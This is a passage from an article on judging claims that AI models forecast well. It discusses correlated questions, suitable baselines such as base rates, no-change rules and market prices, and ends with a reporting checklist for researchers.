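The calculation above assumes that questions are independent, but many are not. Questions asked in September 2024 about American policy in 2025 often depended on who would win the presidential election. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which a hidden coin flip determines whether every question has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of resolving Yes. One entrant always forecasts 67%, another always forecasts 33%, and an honest one forecasts 50%. Over many questions, one of the first two almost certainly wins, and the honest forecaster comes second. A calibrated baseline can lose in the same way when enough bold models enter, so a model that beats it should have to do so again in another period, on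 questions that depend on different events.

### Too weak, or too strong?

Beating a rule that takes five seconds to apply is a meaningful test, because many of the models above failed it. In sport and films, as Astral Codex Ten discusses, markets beat crude statistical models by only 3% to 6%. If traders with an incentive to be right improve on a crude model by only that much, even a small improvement over it is an achievement.

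The objection is stronger for world events, where a moderately informed person can improve a lot on a constant base rate. A better simple rule answers it there by forecasting no change on each question, with a probability that reflects the time left. This rule takes more effort than a constant but still needs no judgment about the news.

The wording of a claim determines its baseline. A system described as better than the crowd has to beat the crowd, while one described only as better than guessing has to beat the simple rules. Some will object that the market is too hard a test because the price already contains everyone's information. A reader of FutureSearch's article made a similar complaint about crowd forecasts, which the reader thought were already superhuman. FutureSearch replied that a few people perform at roughly that level, and that the papers themselves had claimed to match or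 beat the crowd. The second reply is better because it takes the baseline from the papers' own claims.

Paleka and colleagues propose that ambitious benchmarks should give the model past market prices and measure its edge over the human crowd. This is fair to a model with web search, which could find the prices anyway. For a closed-book model, a price from the end of its training, like the ones Douven used, is fairer. A model that loses to either price can still be useful, because combining its forecast with the price can be more accurate than using the price alone, and many questions have no active market.

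### A reporting checklist

A claim of forecasting skill is easy to judge if the people making it do the following:

- Give the date of the forecasts, the model's training cutoff, and whether it could search the web or see a market price.
- Give the number of questions, their source, any filters, and the share that resolved Yes.
- Name the main baseline before seeing any scores.
- Score 50%, the base rate and no change on the same questions, using probabilities from earlier data. Add the favourite or a simple statistical model where one exists.
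- Where there is a market, score its price from the day of the forecast.
- Report the average paired difference from each baseline with a 95% confidence interval, and how many models or versions entered.
- For a backtest, explain how the test kept out later information, and repeat it on live questions before claiming to match people.
- In a comparison with people, say who they were, when they forecast and how much time they had.
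- Publish every forecast, so that others can add a baseline.
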